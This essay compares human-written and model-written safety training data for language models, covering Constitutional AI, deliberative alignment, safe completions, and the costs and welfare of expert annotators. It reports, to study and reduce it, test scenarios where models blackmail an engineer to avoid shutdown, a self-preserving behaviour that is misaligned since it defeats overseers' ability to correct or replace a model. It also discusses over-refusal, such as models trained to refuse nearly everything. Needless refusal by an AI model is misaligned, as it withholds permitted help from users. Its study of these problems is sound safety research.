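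Bai and colleagues began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then asked the model to identify what was harmful in its answer, and then to rewrite the answer to remove it. The revised answer warns that the hacking is an invasion of privacy and could lead to legal trouble. The model critiqued and revised its answer to each prompt four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The 182,831 prompts produced more than 730,000 revised answers, which the researchers used to fine-tune a pretrained model.

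In the reinforcement learning stage, a model also took over judging harm. It was given two answers to a prompt and one of the principles, and it chose the better answer. These choices trained the reward model. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

Crowdworkers judged the final model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, and it was almost never evasive. But those labels had rewarded evasive answers. Constitutional AI therefore beat a weak version of human supervision, and the researchers didn't test it against a careful one.

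The model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions usually improved the answer anyway. Most of the benefit came in the first round. When one user asked how to steal from a grocery store, the first revision advised against it and suggested food banks. A human editor would have stopped there. The next critique described the revision as perfect, but the one after that called for stronger discouragement, so the model added "Please do not commit a crime." The following critique was that the talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nothing suggested that a child was asking.

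OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that used much longer rules and taught them directly to the company's o-series models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. People wrote the safety policies. For each training prompt, the company gave a model the relevant policy, recorded the model's reasoning and answer, and used a second model, which also had access to the policy, to filter out bad examples. OpenAI then deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned on the remaining examples.

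If $s$ is the policy, $x$ the prompt, $c$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer, the two steps are

$$(c, y) \sim p_{\text{writer}}(\,\cdot \mid s, x), \qquad L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(c, y \mid x)$$

The model that writes the example answers sees the policy, $s$, but the model being trained does not. The trained model has to learn what the policy contains to predict reasoning that keeps referring to it. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward model that could read the policy. Constitutional AI, by contrast, used its principles to shape the answers but left them out of the training data.

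No person wrote or labelled any of the answers. OpenAI reports that the resulting model, o1, was better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models at both resisting attempts to trick it and answering harmless questions. But the models were finished products that differed in many ways, and the harmless questions came from XSTest, the set of trick questions, so the comparison is weak evidence about who should write the answers.

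### Rewarding a partial answer

The safe-completion training that OpenAI introduced in 2025 is supported by a better comparison. It kept the same procedure for writing demonstrations but changed the instruction to the model that wrote them. The model now chose between a full answer, a safe completion, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives, rather than between complying and refusing.

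The larger change was to the reward. Yuan and colleagues gave each answer a score for helpfulness, $h$, and a score for safety, $s$, both between 0 and 1, and multiplied them:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here are invented scores for three answers to the question about car thieves' strategies, each calculated by multiplying helpfulness by safety. A full set of instructions is perfectly helpful but unsafe, so it earns $1.0 \times 0 = 0$. A curt refusal is safe but nearly useless, so it earns $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. A broad overview of common methods earns $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. The helpfulness score also rewards well-explained refusals and safe alternatives, so the model can earn something even when it has to decline.

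One of the researchers' examples shows the problem the new training was meant to fix. A user asks what current, battery and wiring are needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The older o3 model gave the full calculation when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused outright when the same request was worded slightly more suspiciously. GPT-5, which had the new training, withheld the numbers, pointed to the fireworks standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered a circuit template for the user to fill in.

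Yuan and colleagues made two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in whether they were trained to refuse or to give safe completions. Reviewers compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. The reviewers hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, so they weren't just checking whether the model had learned it. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automated grader found the two models equally safe and the safe-completion model about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

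The automated results look even better on malicious requests, where helpfulness rose by more than one point. But a model trained to add advice and alternatives was bound to gain, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, a refusal with safety advice 2, and one with useful alternatives 3. Safety slipped slightly on malicious requests about wrongdoing, though the researchers think the additional failures were mostly minor.

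This is strong evidence about how the rules and the reward affect trained models. The safe-completion model's demonstrations came from a model, and Yuan and colleagues don't describe the other version as learning from human writers. The gain came from people deciding to accept partial answers and choosing how to score them. A biologist's judgement would matter a great deal in deciding where a "high-level" answer about a virus ends and a usable protocol begins, and it belongs in the policy.

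### Which training text carries over to new situations

A set of rules is useful only if the model applies them to requests that nobody anticipated. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their tests put a model in charge of a fictional task and gave it an opportunity to do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The tests did not cover refusing users' requests, but the results are the most direct evidence on what a demonstration has to contain for a model to apply its lesson to new situations.

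The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of conversations, all written by Claude, and measured how often it misbehaved across three such tests.

| Training conversations | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| The same scenarios, with the AI also reasoning about its values | 3% |
| Advice to users facing an ethical dilemma, before the final rewrite | 19% |
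| Advice to users facing an ethical dilemma, after the final rewrite | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of the right choice, in situations very close to the test, barely helped. To get the much better answers in the third row, the researchers added instructions about ethics and openness to the prompt while Claude was writing, then removed them before training, much as OpenAI had done with its policies. The AI declined to do anything wrong in both sets of examples, but it consistently explained why only in the second. Kim and Kim similarly found that training on rationales works better than training on refusal statements.

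The advice conversations worked with far less text, about 3 million tokens, although they were very different from the tests. In one, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act without human approval in more cases, and asks what the new threshold should be. Claude declines to name a number, asks why an earlier automatic response cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests approving some responses in advance. Claude is advising on the user's dilemma here rather than facing one itself. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour than models trained on the test-like scenarios.

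The last two rows differ in one step. After Claude wrote an answer, another instance of Claude compared it with the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and act, and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. Without this step, most of the benefit disappeared. Rewriting the users' prompts made no clear difference.

Anthropic also trained models on articles and other documents about the constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Models wrote these texts too, but the texts contained no demonstrations. Together they reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and in a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, the company's models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never used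 blackmail in this test, whereas one earlier model did so up to 96% of the time.

People wrote the constitution and the instructions for each step. They also read samples of the output and wrote down what annoyed them. In one note, they complained that the invented users introduced themselves by name and explained far too much, which real people rarely do. In another, they banned common names such as Chen and Sarah because the model kept using them. A note like this changes thousands of conversations at once, and only someone who has read many of them could write it.

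Kutasov and colleagues didn't test answers written by people, so 3 million tokens written by an ethicist might have worked better or worse than Claude's. Their tests cover a few kinds of misconduct, and they say their audits may miss others. It's also unclear whether a method for teaching values would teach facts. A model can learn why blackmail is wrong from its own explanations because it already has that information, but if it has wrongly learned that surgeons don't use needles in cataract operations, training it on its own writing won't correct the error.

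### Errors, sameness and oversight

The most serious objection to letting models write the answers is that the trained model inherits whatever the writing model gets wrong. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in models trained with OpenAI's method back to the base model. Filtering the answers may not help if the filter makes the same mistakes as the writing model. When Kutasov and colleagues used the reward model they had at the time to select training conversations, the results were worse than with a separately instructed judge. They suspect that the reward model, like Claude itself, had a poor sense of how to behave in these situations.

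Human writers make mistakes too, and on OpenAI's tests recent models already outscore unaided physicians. But if a single model writes every answer and always gives the six-hour fasting rule, the trained model will always give it too. If only one human writer in ten gives that rule, the trained model will tend to give it about as rarely. A mistake that appears everywhere is easier to find, though, and adding one line to the instructions can remove it from the whole set. Developers can also choose which model writes the answers. Anthropic drafted its advice conversations with Claude Sonnet 4 instead of the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more likely to misbehave in the tests.

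A related complaint is that the answers all sound the same. When Bai and colleagues trained their model for too long, it began telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts, including one asking whether white people are superior. Kim and Kim showed that a stock opening can also make a model refuse harmless questions. Drawing the principles at random made the answers more varied, and so did Anthropic's practice of having Claude list many types of document before writing any.

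The ophthalmologists disagreed about whether sameness is a fault. One said that a village patient may swim in a well and a city patient in a pool, so they need different advice about swimming. Another said that a hospital wants all its surgeons to give the same date for the follow-up visit. Both can be right, because the first was talking about patients' circumstances and the second about a decision. A set of demonstrations should probably be consistent about what the model will and won't do, but vary the wording and the kinds of people asking.

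Bai and colleagues themselves raised a third worry, that developers who need less human feedback can more easily release a model that people haven't properly tested or observed. They replied that tens of thousands of human labels don't provide much oversight either, because nobody can read and summarize them all, while anyone can read 16 principles and object to one. They are right about the principles, but reading them doesn't show what the model learned from them. *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a commentary from outside Anthropic, argues that a short principle points the model to the large amount of information about human values it picked up in pretraining. If so, much of what the model does in a difficult case depends on text that no policy author chose.

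People are also leaving more of the process to models. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude worked on its own to train other models to do better on public tests of deception and similar faults. As models do more of this work, it becomes more important to have some tests that people wrote and graded without first seeing a model's suggestions.

### What is left for the expert

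Under these methods, a psychiatrist or pharmacist writes few or no answers and instead works on the rules and checks the output. This arguably wastes what experts know best. Much clinical knowledge consists of recognising a problem on sight, and a doctor who would instantly correct the sentence about the needle might never think to write a rule about it.

The ophthalmologists' edits suggest that much of their knowledge could become rules. Many of the changes would fit on one page: give fasting advice for a local anaesthetic, quote prices in rupees, use the local name for the operation, leave out "consult your doctor" at the end, and answer yes or no first when the question allows it. Others need a decision first. For example, the hospital would have to settle whether patients may wash their hair after one week or two. The model would then apply that answer consistently, which the doctors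 did not do when editing.

The needle error is a plain factual mistake that fits neither group. No one would predict it, and someone who knows the operation has to read the answer to find it. So experts would have to keep reading at least a sample of the answers and turn what they find into new rules. OpenAI already turns its physicians' comments into rubrics, and its rule-based rewards would need the same upkeep.

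Experts miss many errors when they review fluent text, so a developer also needs to measure what share its reviewers catch. It could use Biro and colleagues' method and include drafts with known errors among those under review. If reviewers catch 30% of the planted errors and also find six real ones, the sample probably contained about 20 real errors, assuming that these are no harder to spot than the planted ones.

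## What each arrangement costs

Reading samples, planting errors and turning comments into rules all take experts' time, which is the most expensive thing a developer buys here. But the hourly rate alone doesn't give the cost of an answer. That also depends on how long the answer takes, who checks it and how often the checker throws it away. The cost of one usable answer is

$$C = \frac{w_w t_w + w_r t_r}{a}$$

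where $w_w$ is the writer's hourly pay, $t_w$ is the time spent writing, $w_r$ and $t_r$ are the same for the reviewer, and $a$ is the share of answers that the reviewer accepts. If the reviewer rejects half, the company pays for two attempts, on average, to get one answer it can use. "Usable" only means that the reviewer let the answer through, so the formula ignores any mistakes the reviewer missed.

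### What writers earn

In the United States, entry-level generalists who train AI models earn $12.50 to $15.50 an hour, according to *AI model training needs are changing*, an article about a 2025 pay report by the recruitment company HireArt. Contractors with steadier projects have earned a little more, but not reliably. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Mercor, a company that recruits people to produce training data, ended a project that paid $21 an hour and offered the same people a new one at $16.

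Doctors cost roughly nine times as much as generalists. Mercor's *Medical Expert*, a job listing open to psychiatrists, offers $130 to $150 an hour. In Mercor's *Physician*, the company offers $128 for a research survey and says it set this rate to match what physicians can expect to earn per hour. Pay in other professions varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's hourly figures of up to $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists, and $120 for software engineers.

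A listing that asks for "experts" does not guarantee high pay. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) found Mercor offering "bilingual experts" as little as $10 an hour. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, a job board that tracks such listings, shows that pay for law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026 ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. Mercor's average rate was $86 an hour in Fortune's report and had reached $110 by October, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026). Generalists' pay has fallen on at least one large project, so the rise may only mean that Mercor now hires more specialists.

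Most of the figures below are advertised rates. A developer that hires through an intermediary would pay the intermediary's margin on top of each.

### Four ways to get one answer

Suppose a company wants example answers about medication, each about as long as the safe completion on paracetamol. It pays crowdworkers $15 an hour, screened contractors $21 and physicians $140. These hourly rates come from the sources above, but the times and the shares of answers accepted in the table are assumptions.

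| Arrangement | Writing or editing (assumed) | Review (assumed) | Accepted (assumed) | Cost of a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician edits a model's draft | 10 min | Contractor, 6 min | 90% | $28 |
| Crowdworker writes, physician reviews | 30 min | Physician, 6 min | 50% | $43 |
| One physician writes | 20 min | Contractor, 6 min | 90% | $54 |
| Two physicians write, a third adjudicates | 20 min each, plus 10 min to adjudicate | Contractor, 6 min | 95% | $125 |

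A crowdworker's half hour of writing costs $7.50, and six minutes of a physician's time costs $14. The total is $21.50 per answer, but only half the answers pass, so each usable one costs $43. The contractor in the other rows checks the answer against the written policy. The cost of generating the draft is small enough to ignore.

Most of the money spent on crowdworkers' answers pays for a doctor to read them, and half of that reading goes to answers the company then discards. Even if the crowdworkers worked for free, a usable answer would still cost $28, about the same as one that a physician edits from a draft.

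Several of the assumptions could change the order:

| Assumption | Value used | What would change the order |
|---|---|---|
| Share of crowdworkers' answers accepted | 50% | Below 40%, this route costs more than one physician writing. Above 76%, it is the cheapest of all. |
| Physician's time to review a crowdworker's answer | 6 min | Above about 8 minutes, it costs more than one physician writing. Below 3, it is the cheapest. |
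| Physician's time to edit a draft | 10 min | Above about 16 minutes, editing costs more than using crowdworkers. |
| Physician's pay | $140 an hour | Below about $74, one physician writing costs less than a crowdworker with review. |

The editing time is the most doubtful estimate. Ten minutes is half the writing time, roughly the ratio Sharma and colleagues measured among their ophthalmologists. But those doctors left most drafts alone, and when they changed one, it took about as long as writing from scratch. If physicians had to change nearly every draft, editing would also cost $54. Drafts about overdoses probably need more changes than drafts about cataract surgery, although current models write better drafts than GPT-4o did.

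Changing all the times by the same proportion would not change the order, but the real times could be much longer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese account of an American investigation into data work, describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote prompts, ideal answers, and detailed checklists of what made each answer ideal. Each task took a few hours. The advertisement that led one of the workers to Mercor offered a starting rate of $45 an hour. At that rate, a three-hour task costs $135 before anyone reviews it. A physician's three hours would cost $420.

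The panel stays the most expensive choice unless reviewers reject more than 60% of the single physician's answers. It may still be worth paying for when the experts disagree about what the model should do, but it makes little sense to pay them to repeat the same argument for every answer. Three physicians could settle a rule in ten hours for $4,200. The panel costs that much more than a single physician after about 60 answers.

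A thousand demonstrations, which was enough to make an early open model much safer, would cost between $28,000 and $125,000 at these prices. The difference between the cheapest and most expensive arrangements would matter a great deal to a university group but very little to a leading AI company. The table's prices are at least plausible, since Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, put a high-quality human annotation at about $100, though this is a rough estimate and not a reported price. At that rate, they calculate that the 600 annotations for SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, would have cost about $60,000, compared with $360 for the computing used to train it.

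### Replacing answers when the policy changes

Demonstrations also go out of date. Mu and colleagues note that safety guidelines change as models become more capable and as users find new things to do with them. Over the life of a set of demonstrations, the cost of each answer becomes

$$C_{\text{life}} = C(1 + nf) + ns$$

where $n$ is the number of policy changes, $f$ is the share of answers that each change makes wrong, and $s$ is the cost of checking one old answer against the new policy. Assume two changes that each spoil 15% of the answers, and a contractor who needs three minutes to check an old one. The physician's answer then rises from $54 to $73, and the edited draft from $28 to $39.

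Changing a principle would cost far more than that. Mu and colleagues' training set had 2,679 prompts that called for a hard refusal. If a new policy required safe completions for all of them, as OpenAI's later approach might for many, it would cost about $145,000 to have physicians write the replacements, or $76,000 to have them edit drafts. If a model writes every answer from the written policy, the developer changes the policy, runs the model again and pays people to check a sample. The lower cost of revision is a stronger financial argument for model-written demonstrations than the price of the original set.

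### What the hourly rate leaves out

Managing the writers adds to the cost. Mu and colleagues audited a sample of the annotators' labels each week to look for gaps in the instructions, then had to write and explain new instructions. For example, they had asked for "diverse" answers and had to keep clarifying the word with concrete examples during collection. If a policy author who earns $100 an hour spends a day a week on this for ten weeks, it adds $8,000. That is $8 per answer if there are a thousand answers and $80 if there are a hundred, which is more than the physician's writing costs.

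Mistakes in the instructions can also stay hidden until the model is trained. The researchers at OpenAI had already paid for the labels and a full reinforcement learning run when they discovered that their annotators' data taught the model to refuse everything. The data lacked examples of bad refusals, which were easy to supply. If it had lacked good answers about self-harm, the researchers would have needed to collect new ones. Mu and colleagues call that much slower than correcting a rule. A corrected rule applies to all the data immediately.

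Specialists also take a long time to find and have other work. Mercor's listing for physicians requires at least 20 hours a week for six weeks. At 20 minutes an answer and 90% acceptance, a thousand demonstrations take 370 hours, which would require slightly more than three psychiatrists working that schedule. A panel would need more than seven. Few practising psychiatrists have 20 spare hours a week, and a company that hires only those who do may end up with an unusual group.

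Workers also bear costs that don't appear in the developer's budget. One writer, a former journalist whom 凤凰网 calls by the pseudonym Katya, joined the project that produced ideal answers and checklists. Mercor paused it two days later and soon cancelled it, while Katya was saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of workers in the Global South who spent 22.7 hours a week on a platform, 7.8 of them unpaid. At that ratio, a nominal $15 an hour comes to about $10. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told AlgorithmWatch that workers on such platforms mostly have to train themselves, in their own time. This is a false economy if they train less as a result and write worse answers. Short contracts also waste training, because writers leave just as they have learned the job.

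### Disturbing material

The best-documented case of harm to workers involved labelling text, not writing example answers. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had paid Sama, an outsourcing company, to have workers in Kenya label passages about child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter that detects such text. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while Sama received $12.50 under the contracts. Four of them told Perrigo the work had scarred them mentally. They were entitled to see counsellors, but said the sessions were rare and didn't help.

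Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, and announced in January 2023 that it would stop all work on sensitive content. That May, more than 150 people in Nairobi who had worked on content for Facebook, TikTok or ChatGPT voted to form a union. With OpenAI's newer method, rule-based rewards, a model reads most of the disturbing text, and the researchers themselves labelled the 518 answers that needed human judgement. This exposes fewer people, but someone still has to write the hard cases and read samples of the output.

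Treating crowdworkers better would not cost much compared with the other expenses. If they spent a fifth of their paid hours on breaks and counselling, a usable answer in the example above would cost $46.75 instead of $43. Doubling their pay instead would raise the cost to $58.

### Unsafe answers and needless refusals

The cheapest arrangement is only a bargain if the trained model behaves as well as it would have with a more expensive one. To judge that, a developer has to decide how bad an unsafe answer is compared with an over-refusal. Mu and colleagues report how often their models made each mistake, but not how bad either mistake is.

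How common dangerous requests are matters as much as how bad each mistake is. Compared with the model trained with rules, the one trained on human data gave unsafe answers to about 3.6 percentage points fewer of the unsafe prompts, but refused 12.3 points more of the safe ones. Let $q$ be the share of sensitive requests that are dangerous, $c_u$ the cost of an unsafe answer and $c_o$ the cost of an over-refusal. The human data is then the better choice if

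$$\frac{c_u}{c_o} > \frac{1-q}{q} \times \frac{12.3}{3.6}$$

If half of the sensitive requests are dangerous, an unsafe answer has to be at least 3.4 times as bad as a needless refusal. That minimum ratio rises to about 31 if one in ten is dangerous, and to about 340 if one in a hundred is. These thresholds are rough because the two differences come from separate sets of prompts. Still, a ratio of 340 is plausible only for the gravest dangers, such as help with a biological weapon. A refusal can also be the more harmful mistake, as it may be for someone coming off benzodiazepines.

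The same difficulty affects the choice between writers. In the worked comparison, having physicians write a thousand answers costs about $26,000 more than having them edit drafts. If 5% of the drafts contain serious errors, and the physicians editing them miss the same share as the doctors answering patient messages did, about 35 errors would remain. If physicians writing unaided made no serious errors, the company would pay around $740 for each error avoided. That is very little to pay to avoid a wrong dose that a model might repeat to thousands of people, but far too much to avoid a trivial slip. But physicians do make errors when they write, and on OpenAI's tests they now make more than the model does, so the company could spend the extra $26,000 and get a worse set of answers.
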